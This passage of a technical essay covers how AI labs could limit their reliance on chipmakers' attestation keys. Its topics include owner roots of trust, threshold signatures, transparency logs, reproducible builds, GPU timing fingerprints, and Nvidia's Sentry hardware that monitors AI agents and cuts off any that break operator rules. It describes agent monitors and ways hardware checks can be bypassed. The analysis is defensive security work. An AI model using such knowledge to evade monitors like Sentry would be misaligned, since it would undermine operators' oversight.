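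The vendor may still be able to take control from the owner. If the file is damaged or missing, the chip enters a recovery mode in which the holder of a vendor recovery key can erase the owner. The method doesn't assume that the file's storage is secure, so a hostile operator could delete the file and, working with the vendor, install a different owner's key. A laboratory that checks the owner's key in each report would notice the change before releasing the weights.

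The chipmaker can permanently disable this override by leaving one fuse value at zero during manufacture. A buyer worried about coercion should ask for this before ordering. The buyer should then keep good backups of the file, because the vendor could no longer recover the chip.

A second signature also can't show that firmware is safe. Caliptra's own code is open, but an owner who signs a GPU's closed firmware is approving something they can't read. The signature would stop someone from secretly giving one customer a different version, but it wouldn't stop them from hiding a function in the version everybody receives.

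### What Nvidia's GPUs support

Nvidia lets customers add their own certificate chains to some of its networking products, including the BlueField-3 network processor and the ConnectX-9 network adapter. Nvidia's *BlueField-3 Certificates* and *ConnectX-9 Certificates* say that customers can use the slots beyond slot 0, which holds Nvidia's own chain.

Nvidia is stricter about the external security chips on its boards. Its *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026) says the company doesn't support anyone else's attestation certificates on them. For some of its networking hardware, *SPDM DSP0274* (2025) lists eight supported commands from version 1.1 of SPDM, none of which installs a certificate. The CHIPS Alliance's method needs version 1.3 or later.

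Nvidia doesn't appear to have published any way to add an owner's certificate chain to a GPU. Gu and colleagues found only Nvidia's chain when they examined the H100, and they describe no way for an owner to add a secret to the fuses. A laboratory can still enrol its GPUs, but it has to keep the certificates in its own verifier, and it can't protect itself if someone copied a GPU's secret before delivery.

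There is also no public evidence that any shipping Nvidia GPU contains Caliptra. ABI Research, a technology consultancy, reports that Nvidia uses a proprietary root of trust in each family of GPUs, even though it helped found the Caliptra project. That fits the H100, whose security processors are Nvidia's own. When ABI Research wrote, sometime after October 2025, no vendor had announced a specific product line with Caliptra. Bryankel claims "broad adoption" of the design but doesn't name any products.

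Large customers might change this. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted in 2022, after conversations with engineers, that Microsoft and Google would require a Caliptra-based root of trust in every processor, network chip and storage controller for their data centres. Nvidia would find it harder to refuse those two companies than to refuse a single laboratory.

Caliptra would make only a tiny part of a GPU open. Bryankel gives its size as 1,640,145 logic gates, or roughly 6.6 million transistors at four per gate, compared with 80 billion transistors in an H100. The buyer would also have to trust that the finished chip matched the published design, because the CHIPS Alliance leaves the foundry's work and the tests after manufacture to the chipmaker. It would still be a considerable improvement, since an owner could add a secret that Nvidia had never held.

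### Security chips on the board

Owners can also use a separate security chip without changing the GPU. Google puts its own Titan chip in its servers. Microsoft's Project Cerberus, announced in 2017, specifies a security controller that checks firmware as it passes between flash memory and a processor. Microsoft (2025) lists both Caliptra, which goes inside chips, and a platform root of trust on a separate management module. OpenTitan is an open-source design that other companies can manufacture.

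OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* gives a new owner keys for signing firmware and controlling later transfers, as well as a new identity for attestation. The new owner needs an endorsement, which comes from the chip's maker in one type of transfer and from the current owner in another. The first buyer presumably needs the maker's endorsement, but later sales can take place without it.

A chip on the board can check only part of a GPU. If connected to the GPU's flash memory, it can hash the firmware there and prevent the GPU from starting when the hash is wrong. But the GSP's firmware arrives with the driver and never passes through the flash memory, and the chip can't read the GPU's fuses, internal registers or working memory. To check what a running GPU is doing, the chip has to request an attestation report, which again depends on Nvidia's keys.

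Someone with physical access may be able to defeat the board chip too. The CHIPS Alliance warns that a reasonably skilled attacker can bypass a separate security chip by putting an interposer on its connection to the flash memory. The security chip would read approved firmware while the GPU received something else. This is one of the alliance's reasons for putting Caliptra inside the processor.

The board chip is more useful for identifying the server. The server's owner can enrol the chip under their own certificate authority, and a laboratory can then require a signature from a known server as well as reports from known GPUs. This would stop a remote attacker who had only Nvidia's keys and an Intel key from imitating the whole machine, but not a dishonest operator, who has the real server and can get its signature.

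Google uses Titan, a security chip it designs itself, in addition to the chipmakers' attestation. For Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the service that runs Apple's larger AI models, Google Cloud combines Titan with Intel's confidential virtual machines and the confidential mode of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Even Google relies on Nvidia's mechanism for Nvidia's GPUs, so a smaller buyer is unlikely to replace it.

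### Accelerators designed by their operator

A company can avoid relying on an outside chipmaker's keys by designing its own accelerator. Google runs its own models on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) it designed, so no separate vendor has to certify the chips to Google. A government that wanted a false certificate would have to get it from Google. If the government could force Google to sign one, it could probably also force Google to hand over the models' weights, so the attestation keys would give it little extra power.

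OpenAI is taking a similar approach with Jalapeño, a chip for running models that it developed with Broadcom. *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Shilov, 2026) reports that development took only nine months. A laboratory with its own chip must protect the chip's signing keys itself, and may be worse at this than Nvidia. But a thief could use those keys only against that laboratory's chips, whereas a stolen Nvidia key might work against many laboratories.

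Other companies still help make these chips. Heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* (2026) reports that Broadcom helped design one of Google's latest TPUs, that MediaTek reportedly leads on the other, and that TSMC apparently manufactures at least the computing parts of both. Any of these companies might be able to alter the hardware, although they don't necessarily hold Google's signing keys.

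The host processor often comes from yet another company. OpenAI's Jalapeño uses AMD's EPYC processors as hosts, according to Roach (2026), *OpenAI's Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC 'Turin' CPUs as hosts*. Google also chose EPYC for the TPU 8tx, announced in November 2026 as its first TPU system with confidential computing. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, AMD's technology checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory. Google has not published important details of the system's security.

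A laboratory that rents TPUs from Google is at a disadvantage because Google is both the owner and the vendor, so the collusion between the two that the NCSC thought so difficult isn't needed. AMD's processor at least brings in a second company, which Google's own Axion processor would not have done.

When TPUs run outside Google's data centres, the chipmaker and the operator are different companies. TechRadar reports that selected customers will be able to install the 8tx in their own data centres, and that Oracle plans to offer TPUs in its cloud. A laboratory that uses a TPU in either setting would depend on Google's keys much as it now depends on Nvidia's.

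AMD sells AI accelerators under the name Instinct. Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026) describes Helios, a rack that combines Instinct MI400 accelerators with AMD's EPYC processors. AMD helped found Caliptra, and ABI Research says AMD leads OpenPRoT, a project to write open firmware that runs on top of Caliptra. It is unclear whether any Instinct accelerator contains Caliptra or accepts an owner's certificate.

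Buying Helios would remove the need to trust Nvidia, but AMD supplies both its processor and its accelerator, so someone who controlled AMD might be able to forge both reports. Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks have the same weakness, since Nvidia designs both the Vera processor and the Rubin GPU.

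## Dividing the root of trust among several parties

An owner's list of accepted GPUs and firmware limits what Nvidia's keys can do, but Nvidia still makes the original decisions alone. If several organisations had to agree on those decisions, issuing a false certificate would require help from outside the company. Ideally, no single government could order both Nvidia and those outsiders to cooperate.

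Four parts of Nvidia's role could be divided: issuing device certificates, signing firmware, approving reference values and designing the chip. The first three each end in a signature, and cryptography can require several people to sign together. Dividing the design means changing who draws and checks the circuits.

Nvidia already uses several keys for each kind of signature, but it arranges them in a chain. To approve reference values for its networking products, it uses a chain that runs from a root authority to a second authority to a product signer. This lets Nvidia keep its root key offline, but an attacker still needs only one of the three keys. The product signer's key is enough to approve a false list of reference values, and somebody with either of the higher keys could create a new product signer.

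### How a threshold signature works

The simplest way to divide an approval is to require several ordinary signatures on the same file. This works for reference values, because the laboratory can program its own verifier to require them all, but not for firmware on existing GPUs, whose boot code checks only a single signature. Several people can instead make a threshold signature together, which solves this problem because it looks like one person's signature.

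FROST is a well-known example. Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg published it in 2020, and the IETF's sister organisation for research issued a specification, RFC 9591, in 2024. FROST produces Schnorr signatures, which use the same kind of elliptic-curve keys as Nvidia's certificates: a private number *d* and a public point *Q* = *dG*. To sign a message *m* alone, the owner picks a fresh random number *r* and computes

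*R* = *rG*, *c* = H(*R*, *Q*, *m*), *z* = *r* + *cd*

The signature is the pair (*R*, *z*). Anyone can check that *zG* = *R* + *cQ*, which holds because *zG* = *rG* + *cdG*.

FROST divides *d* among *n* holders, any *t* of whom can sign, by hiding it in a polynomial *f* of degree *t* − 1 with *f*(0) = *d*. Holder *i* receives the share *dᵢ* = *f*(*i*). When *t* is 2, the polynomial is a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at *d*. If the line is 7 + 3*x*, then *d* is 7 and the first three holders receive 10, 13 and 16. Any two of these points determine the line, but a single point is consistent with every possible value of *d*.

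Holders can also recover *d* by multiplying their shares by known numbers *λᵢ* and adding the results. For the first and third holders these numbers are 3/2 and −1/2, which gives 15 − 8 = 7. (The real scheme uses whole numbers that wrap around at a very large prime.) FROST does this multiplication inside the signature, so the holders never have to bring their shares together:

1. Each of the *t* participating holders picks two random numbers, *aᵢ* and *bᵢ*, and publishes the points *aᵢG* and *bᵢG*.
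2. A coordinator sends every participant the message *m* and the list *B* of all the published points.
3. Each participant decides whether to sign *m*. Those who agree calculate a number *ρᵢ* = H(*i*, *m*, *B*) for every participant, add up all the points *aᵢG* + *ρᵢbᵢG* to get *R*, and compute *c* = H(*R*, *Q*, *m*).
4. Each participant returns *zᵢ* = *aᵢ* + *ρᵢbᵢ* + *cλᵢdᵢ*.
5. The coordinator adds the *zᵢ* together to get *z*.

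The pair (*R*, *z*) is an ordinary Schnorr signature under *Q*. The numbers *ρᵢ* tie each contribution to one message and one group of participants. Without them, a dishonest participant could open many signing sessions at once and combine the contributions from them into a signature on a message that nobody else approved.

If Nvidia generated *d* and handed out the shares, it could keep a copy of *d*. The holders can avoid this by creating the shares together. Each holder chooses a random polynomial and sends every other holder one point on it. Each then adds up the points received to get a share of a key that nobody has ever seen.

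Nvidia's existing GPUs would not accept a FROST signature, because their boot code checks RSA signatures on firmware. Threshold versions of RSA have existed for more than twenty years, and the GPUs should accept the signatures these produce. But Nvidia would have to divide a firmware key that it already holds, and it couldn't prove that it had deleted every copy. Customers would have much better reason to trust a future chip whose fuses contained the hash of a key that several organisations had generated together. A new chip should also use signatures that resist quantum computers, and FROST signatures do not. Researchers have published threshold versions of ML-DSA, which is designed to resist them, but these versions are newer and less tested.

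### The chance that enough holders fail

Suppose an attacker can corrupt each holder with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least *t* of the *n* holders are corrupt is

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *t* to *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* holders out of *n*. For five holders with a threshold of three and *p* = 0.1, the terms are 0.0081 for exactly three corrupt holders, 0.00045 for four and 0.00001 for all five. The total is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single holder.

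The formula assumes that the holders fail independently, which they may not. If there is also a 5% chance that one government can compel all five, the total becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 5.8%

Most of the remaining risk comes from the government the holders share. Adding more holders in the same country hardly helps, because the total risk can't fall below 5%.

In every arrangement in the table, each holder has a 14.5% chance of failing, either through individual corruption or because a government compels it.

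| Arrangement | Chance that an attacker can sign |
|---|---|
| One holder | 14.5% |
| Any three of five, all under one government | 5.8% |
| Any five of nine, all under one government | 5.1% |
| Any three of five, each under a different government | 2.4% |

The last row assumes that each of the five governments has a 5% chance of compelling its holder, independently of the others. Allied governments may instead act together, as the United States and West Germany did when they jointly owned Crypto AG. The inputs are invented, so the percentages don't estimate Nvidia's actual risk. Even so, somebody choosing the holders should probably worry more about their locations than about their number.

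Dividing a key also lets some holders block the others. With *n* holders and a threshold of *t*, any *n* − *t* + 1 of them can prevent a signature by refusing or being unavailable. If each holder independently has a 10% chance of being unavailable, three-of-five signing fails about 0.9% of the time. Raising the threshold to four cuts the risk of a false signature to about 0.05%, assuming the holders' risks are independent, but signing then fails about 8% of the time.

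This is a serious drawback when Nvidia needs to release an urgent security fix. A state that was exploiting the flaw could order the holders in its territory to delay their signatures. Nvidia could keep a spare key for emergencies, but attackers would then target it. It might be better to require several holders to approve new firmware but let any one of them withdraw approval from an old version. Laboratories would then at least stop sending weights to machines with the flaw, although those GPUs might sit idle until the holders signed the fix.

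### What the other signers would check

A second signature adds little if whoever provides it signs everything Nvidia sends, just as DigiNotar's hardware modules signed whatever an intruder sent. The other signers therefore need a way to tell proper requests from improper ones, and the method differs for certificates, firmware and reference values.

Before signing a device certificate, the parties need to know that the GPU exists and that its private key is inside it. An independent organisation could put its own staff and signing equipment in the factory, but the equipment would have to approve chips at the speed of the production line, and the software that prepared the signing requests sent to it would then be a target for attackers.

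Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, an essay by a security specialist who once consulted for DigiNotar, proposes splitting a certificate authority's software into two programs. The first checks the identity evidence and decides whether the rules allow a certificate. The second signs the certificate with the authority's private key, but only after independently checking the first program's attestation and the facts behind its decision. Each runs in a separate protected environment, and the key's custodian releases it only to a published version of the signing program. Someone who broke into the first program could not make the second sign whatever they liked.

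Under this proposal, somebody who fed false production records into the system might still get a certificate for a GPU that doesn't exist. Unmitigated Risk also acknowledges that anyone checking the result has to trust the vendor whose chips provide the protected environments. If Nvidia adopted the design, it would therefore need to run both programs on another company's processors. Otherwise, its attestation would depend on keys protected by that same attestation.

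Two organisations could also certify the same GPU separately, without sharing a key. The Open Compute Project's draft allows one device to have several certificate owners at once, each with its own root. A laboratory could require certificates from both Nvidia and, say, a European testing body that had examined the card. This resembles enrolment by the owner, except that many customers could share the cost of inspection.

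The other signers need to examine the code before approving firmware and reference values. One firmware version runs on thousands of GPUs, so there are far fewer of these approvals and a careful review is feasible.

### Transparency logs

A transparency log makes a secret approval hard to hide, though it doesn't prevent one. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash covers the whole log. The operator signs and publishes this top hash. To prove that the log contains an entry, the operator supplies the neighbouring hashes on the path from that entry to the top. A log with a million entries needs only 20 such hashes. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's, so the operator can't delete an entry without detection.

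Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency, the best-known system of this type, after the DigiNotar attack. Certificate authorities submit website certificates to public logs, which return signed timestamps. Since 2018, Chrome has refused newly issued public certificates without these timestamps.

In September 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. The security company Symantec had issued it during testing and at first reported 23 unauthorised test certificates. After Google found more, Symantec reported another 164 for existing domains and 2,458 for unregistered domains. Google then required Symantec to log all its certificates.

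In a more recent case, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used Cloudflare internet service, between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina described them as internal tests. The certificates were in public logs the whole time, but nobody reported them until September 2025. Cloudflare admitted that its monitoring should have caught them.

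The two cases show that someone has to read the log. Verifiers also have to reject certificates that aren't in it, since an attacker with a stolen signing key would otherwise not submit the false certificate. Verifiers would have to compare the log's top hash with copies that other people had seen, because a dishonest operator could show one version of the log to a target and another to everyone else. Independent witnesses can make this easier by signing each top hash after checking that it extends the previous one.

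A log of GPU certificates would be harder to monitor than a log of website certificates. Cloudflare knows which certificates it has requested for its own addresses, but only Nvidia knows which GPUs it has made. A customer could check that the log contained exactly one certificate for each GPU it had bought, but not whether any other certificate belonged to a real GPU. An auditor who counted the chips leaving the factory might notice that the log contained too many certificates, but a few extra ones could be mistaken for those of scrapped chips. Nvidia might also object to a public log that revealed its production figures.

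Logs suit firmware and reference values better. If every laboratory's verifier required proof that firmware had been logged, an attacker couldn't approve hostile firmware for one target without leaving a public record of its hash. Because the firmware is closed, the hash alone would reveal little, so customers should also insist on being able to download each logged version. Researchers could then ask why any version that Nvidia had never announced existed.

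The IETF's working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) has been drafting a general version of this system. A supplier signs a statement about a product, such as a firmware hash, and submits it to a "transparency service". The service checks the statement against its rules, adds it to a log and returns a signed receipt. The customer's verifier checks both the supplier's signature and the receipt. Microsoft has published an open-source prototype of such a service. SCITT's statements use a signature format called COSE. Nvidia's newer reference-value files, which it uses for networking products, use the same format, so they might need little change before Nvidia could log them.

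In Private Cloud Compute, Apple already publishes every production build for inspection, and a customer's device refuses to send data to a server whose software isn't in Apple's log. Unmitigated Risk emphasises that the device makes this decision instead of the service. This is an improvement, but Apple also makes the device and supplies its updates, so a government that could coerce Apple might force it to change the check. A laboratory that writes its own verifier doesn't have this problem.

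### Outside review and reproducible builds

In 2023 the Open Compute Project launched S.A.F.E., a programme in which approved security firms review the firmware of data-centre hardware. The vendor gives the reviewers its source code, and they publish a short signed report with a hash of the firmware and a list of its remaining flaws. A large customer can rely on the report instead of commissioning its own audit.

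A laboratory could go further and require the reviewer, as well as Nvidia, to sign the reference values. Nvidia would then need the reviewer's cooperation or signing key to get hostile firmware accepted. Nvidia has not published a way to calculate the GPU's measurements, so the reviewer would have to show how they relate to the firmware hash in the report.

But the programme was designed to find mistakes by honest vendors, and a reviewer may miss a carefully hidden back door. The vendor also chooses and pays the reviewer. A reviewer in the same country as Nvidia might receive the same secret order, so two reviewers under different governments would be better than one.

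Reviewers also need to know that the firmware on the GPU came from the source code they read. In an attack discovered in 2020, intruders altered the build system of the software company SolarWinds so that it swapped in a malicious source file while compiling an update. The company signed the result, and about 18,000 customers downloaded it. Someone who read only the company's stored source code would have found nothing wrong.

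Reproducible builds address this problem. The developer fixes the compiler version, settings, timestamps and anything else that affects the result, so that anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file. If several people do this on separate computers and their hashes match the signed release, an attacker would have had to tamper with all their computers, or with the source code or compiler they shared.

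Reviewers could compile Nvidia's code under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the hash, so the source code wouldn't have to be public. Unmitigated Risk suggests something similar for closed code, with outsiders checking the source and build process. Unlike most ways of dividing Nvidia's authority, this would work with GPUs already in use, because the laboratory's verifier can require the reviewers' signatures without any change to the chip. It would protect against a stolen firmware key or an altered build, but not against someone using a key to certify fake GPUs.

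### Reports from several vendors

A laboratory can already require one attestation report from an Intel processor and another from an Nvidia GPU. For some attacks, but not all, adding a network card from a third company would turn the server into a three-of-three threshold scheme, in which an attacker has to control every vendor.

Suppose an attacker has an independent 10% chance of controlling each vendor. To imitate the whole server on another computer, the attacker would need to control all three vendors, and the chance of that is 0.1³, or 0.1%. But the processor and GPU in the genuine server both handle the decrypted weights, so controlling either vendor could be enough to steal them if the data-centre operator cooperated. The chance of controlling at least one of those two vendors is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If the network card can also read the weights, the chance is 27%. If one vendor made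 all three parts, both risks would be 10%.

A threshold signature gives each holder only a share of the key, which is useless alone, but each processor that works on a model in a server holds weights in readable form. Adding vendors therefore makes a server harder to counterfeit but gives more companies the ability to leak what is inside it. A laboratory mainly worried about remote impersonation should want several vendors, while one that puts its model in a hostile building may gain nothing from them.

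Even the 0.1% figure is too optimistic for current systems, because TEE.fail showed that the reports may not prove that the devices are in the same server. An attacker who could borrow a network card's report as well as a GPU's would need to defeat only one of the three vendors.

The Trusted Platform Module in Nvidia's switch tray has one key certified by Nvidia and another certified by the module's maker, a small example of how two vendors might vouch for the same device. According to Nvidia, the maker's key can only decrypt. Trusted Platform Modules support a standard test in which a verifier encrypts a challenge that the module will decrypt only if it holds both keys. A customer could use this test to confirm that the key Nvidia certified is in a genuine module. This would make a switch tray harder to fake, but the module's reports cover only the tray's bootloaders and start-up settings,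 and the arrangement does not extend to the GPU's own key.

A second vendor is more clearly useful for a component that can block the weights from leaving but never sees them unencrypted. For instance, if hostile GPU firmware tried to send the weights out, a network card from another company could block traffic to unapproved addresses, and the GPU's maker could not switch off that protection. Nvidia introduced security hardware with a similar role in the autumn of 2026, but Nvidia also makes the components that this hardware guards.

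### Nvidia's security hardware of October 2026

*Nvidia built the AI factory* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Nvidia launched a platform for controlling AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and take actions on their own, at the end of September. The platform includes a hardware-based watchdog called Sentry. On 21 October Nvidia released a reference design for the whole system. According to *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (Pogorelec, 2026), Rubin GPUs run the models, Vera processors run the agents' software, and BlueField-4 processors run Sentry.

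BlueField-4 is a data processing unit, which handles networking, storage and security separately from the server's main processor. In Nvidia's (2026) design, it controls the only route between an agent and its model. A program called DOCA Tower decrypts the agent's traffic, compares each request with the operator's rules and inspects the replies. A second program, DOCA Argus, reads parts of the server's memory directly to check what is running. If an agent breaks the rules, Sentry can cut it off within milliseconds. Sentry also keeps tamper-evident records for investigators.

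Because Sentry runs on separate hardware, an agent or intruder that takes over the main processor can't simply turn it off. Nvidia says the operator can trust Sentry even when they can't trust the host. This is a sensible design against a misbehaving agent, a thief who breaks in over the network, or a bug in the server's software.

A BlueField-4 offers much less protection against somebody who controls Nvidia. It has its own hardware root of trust and can attest to its firmware, according to Converge Digest's *Nvidia launches BlueField 4 DPU*, but Nvidia makes that root of trust too. An attacker who could sign and approve hostile firmware for the GPU could presumably do the same for the BlueField, so that the GPU leaked the weights and the BlueField let them through. Both devices' attestation reports would look correct, and the second would give the laboratory no additional assurance.

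A full Vera Rubin rack contains 72 GPUs, 36 processors, network adapters, BlueField units and switches, all from Nvidia. The smaller parts contain more Nvidia security chips. According to its guide, the switch tray has separate ones for the management controller, the main processor's start-up firmware, a programmable chip and the NVLink switch. Each chip has its own key, but Nvidia certifies all the keys. Adding another of these chips therefore doesn't make the rack less dependent on Nvidia, just as adding a sixth holder to a threshold scheme adds little protection if one government can compel all six.

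Separate chips and keys still limit the damage from smaller thefts. Somebody who extracts the key from one GPU can't use it to impersonate a BlueField, and a thief with one factory's provisioning key may be unable to certify other kinds of device. Engineers may also reasonably call the BlueField an independent layer because the host can't interfere with it. But the same company signs for all the chips, so they count as a single root of trust if someone coerces that company or steals its signing keys.

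Argus also gives the BlueField wide access to the server. Nvidia says Argus can copy selected parts of the host's memory without using the host's software. Nvidia also says every Vera Rubin compute and storage system contains a BlueField-4. A confidential virtual machine should prevent such a device from reading its memory. If the operator made an exception to let Argus inspect the virtual machine, the BlueField would become another component that could leak the weights.

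Relying on a common supplier also exposes everyone to the same mistakes. Kerravala recalls that in 2025 the security company Wiz found a critical flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit that let programs escape their isolated environment. He points out that a flaw in code beneath nearly every AI workload puts the whole industry at risk. The operator could reduce this risk by putting another company's firewall outside the rack, under keys that Nvidia doesn't control.

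### Chips that rival states could both trust

Requiring several parties to sign the firmware doesn't divide trust in the chip's design. If one company designs the circuits, five signers can all approve sound firmware for a compromised chip. This problem is hardest for rival states that want to use chips to verify an AI agreement, because each will suspect any chip the other has made.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a "guarantee processor" to each AI chip and sealing both in a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor could verify claims about the chip's use, such as the amount of computing in a training run, without revealing the model or its data. It could also enforce rules, and the right to set them could belong to the chip's owner, a quorum of states or some group in between. A quorum could approve changes with a threshold signature.

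The companion report *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers ways to build this, from changing the software on existing accelerators to making custom hardware. It favours open-source hardware, whose design anyone can examine, and verification functions that can be updated as technology changes. Such updates need a firmware-signing key, which would become the most important thing for the states to divide.

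*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes several ways rivals could come to trust a chip. They could examine an existing design until they were satisfied, or develop a new one together. They could also use redundant or adversarial designs, and choose a different approach for each component.

For redundancy, each chip could have two guarantee processors, one designed by each state, and run only when both authorized it. Neither state could then secretly relax the rules, but either could stop the chip, much as a few holders can block a threshold signature. If both processors could read the weights, either could leak them. Redundancy is therefore better suited to enforcing an agreement than to keeping a model secret. To protect secrecy, designers would have to give each processor only the information it needed, such as a count of operations.

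The factory could also depart from the agreed design, so the international report discusses overseeing production and tracking chips through the supply chain, with intelligence agencies expected to look for violations. The states would also have to account for AI chips they already owned that lacked guarantee processors.

Nuclear disarmament offers a modest precedent. Britain and Norway jointly developed a device that checks whether a container holds a nuclear warhead but shows the inspector only a yes or no, since the full measurement would reveal secrets about the weapon. They built it together because neither the inspector nor the host would trust equipment made by the other side alone. The device used simple electronics that both sides could examine, which is hardly possible for an accelerator with tens of billions of transistors. Both sides might be able to examine a small guarantee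 processor, but the accelerator beside it would still come from one company.

### Which designs exist

The parts for dividing approval of reference values are the most advanced, but laboratories would have to assemble them. The table lists the status of each design in December 2026.

| Design | What it would divide or expose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold signatures | Any signing key | In use for other purposes, such as protecting cryptocurrency; Nvidia has announced no use for GPU attestation |
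| Several ordinary signatures on reference values | Approval of firmware | Technically possible now in a laboratory's own verifier |
| Certificate Transparency | Secret website certificates | In everyday use |
| SCITT logs | Secret approvals of firmware and reference values | Draft standards and prototypes |
| S.A.F.E. reviews | Review of firmware | Operating since 2023 |
| Reproducible builds | Differences between source code and released firmware | In use for open software; no public method for Nvidia's closed GPU firmware |
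| Two-part certificate authority | Issuing certificates | Proposed |
| Reports from separate processor and GPU vendors | Identification of the server | In use, but with weak links between the reports |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Rules for the chip and, in some versions, its design | Proposed |

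## Evidence that does not rest on the chipmaker's keys

An owner's list of accepted GPUs doesn't stop somebody who copied a GPU's keys before delivery. But chips of the same model differ physically in tiny, unplanned ways, some of which software can measure. Copying a GPU's keys doesn't give the thief a second chip with the same differences.

### Timing fingerprints

A data-centre GPU contains many small processors, called streaming multiprocessors, spread across the chip. Each one waits a slightly different time for data from a given part of memory, depending partly on the route the data takes. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, used these delays as a fingerprint. Their program times a chain of memory reads on one multiprocessor at a time, producing a table of delays, in clock cycles, for every multiprocessor. The program needs no special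 privileges, so a customer can run it on a rented GPU.

The researchers tested five rented GPUs. On an RTX 5090 under full load for six hours, the delays typically varied by 0.09 cycles, or 0.025% of the average. They then compared that card with an RTX PRO 6000, and a simple classifier assigned all 358 multiprocessors to the correct card. This result is weaker than it sounds because the two cards are different products, with different numbers of multiprocessors and amounts of cache, while an impostor would presumably use the same model of card.

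*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compares two L40 cards. Their average delays were almost equal, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but their patterns of delay across multiprocessors correlated at only 0.63. According to the paper, the difference probably comes from manufacturing variation combined with which two of the 144 multiprocessors Nvidia disabled on each card. The disabled pair alone couldn't identify every card in a large fleet, because there are only 10,296 possible pairs. Two cards are also too few to estimate an error rate, and these two ran different drivers.

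A fingerprint that stays the same is easy to replay, because a dishonest host could record the table once and later return it with a little noise added. The hashes of the measurements in Alpay and Alpay's certificate would expose later changes to the table, but they don't prove that the GPU produced it.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) makes the fingerprint depend on a random seed that the verifier sends. Threads on different multiprocessors race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed varies from GPU to GPU. The seed determines which threads take part and how long each one waits, so an old answer is useless for a new seed.

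The experiment used 24 rented H200s, each running the program ten times with each of two seeds. The closest match among the stored fingerprints was the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Running the test twice and using the better match identified the right GPU every time, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.5% to 100%. These figures measure how well the test distinguishes 24 known GPUs, not how often it would accept an unknown one.

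The verifier has to record the GPU's answers before giving up control of it. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so eight runs for each of 1,000 seeds would take more than six hours per GPU. Tee and Happel haven't tested whether the fingerprints survive ageing, transport or temperature changes, or whether an attacker could simulate a GPU well enough to predict its answers.

Both papers also propose checking a GPU's location with fingerprints instead of the signing key that such checks normally need. Alpay and Alpay timed signals from 168 public measurement stations and placed a B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre. Tee and Happel's method is harder to combine with such timing, because an attacker who ran the 2.9-second program 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of about 2,900 kilometres.

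### Challenges that only the genuine chip can answer in time

A verifier can also use timing to test what a GPU is running. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) describes two earlier schemes, SWATT and Pioneer, in which a program computes a checksum of its own code while the verifier times it. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) adapted this idea to Nvidia's A100.

The verifier sends the GPU a set of random challenges. The program on the GPU reads its own code in an unpredictable order and combines what it reads into a checksum, keeping every multiprocessor busy. An attacker who has altered the program has to redirect each read of an altered location to a clean copy, which slows the checksum because the GPU has no spare capacity.

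In the main test, an honest run took 0.4941 seconds on average. Ivanov and colleagues set the limit at 0.4964 seconds, which would reject an honest GPU about 0.5% of the time. They then took a loop that runs 100,000 times and added one instruction that does nothing. Even the fastest of these runs took 0.4966 seconds, just over the limit.

That version lacked one of SAGE's defences, code that changes itself as it runs. Without this, an attacker might run an altered program while computing the checksum from a clean copy elsewhere in memory. Adding it reduced the GPU to 75% of its peak speed, which left idle time that an attacker could use. A further change restored full speed, but the verifier then needed 8 to 39 minutes to check one answer.

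SAGE needs no secret inside the GPU, but it relies on the GPU's hardware, Nvidia's driver and an Intel enclave in the same computer being trustworthy. It would also be a poor test for hostile firmware on the GPU's management processors, because that firmware could probably stay idle during the checksum and avoid slowing it down.

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) trust neither the host nor the GPU. They time four kinds of task: searching for a number whose hash meets a condition, running calculations that must be done in sequence, multiplying large matrices, and hashing random data stored in the GPU's memory. The last task shows whether the data is still in that memory. If the host has moved it to make room for another job, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. This adds roughly *S*/*B* seconds for *S* bytes over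 a connection that carries *B* bytes per second, or about a second for 64 gigabytes at 64 gigabytes per second.

Monfared and colleagues call their measurements heuristic indicators, not proofs. They also use small rounding differences to identify the model of GPU, but another GPU of the same model would pass this check. The tests can help an inspector estimate how busy a GPU is, but they can't show that it is keeping an AI model's weights secret.

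### Physical unclonable functions

Chip designers can also build a fingerprint into the hardware, called a physical unclonable function (PUF). The owner enrols a PUF by recording its responses to a set of challenges, and later checks that it still gives the same responses. According to *Using Preformed Resistive Random Access Memory* (2025), the most widely available type uses SRAM, a fast kind of memory whose cells settle into a pattern of ones and zeros at power-on. Small variations in manufacturing make the pattern differ between chips. In *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs* (2015), Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen looked for such patterns in the shared memory of Nvidia GPUs.

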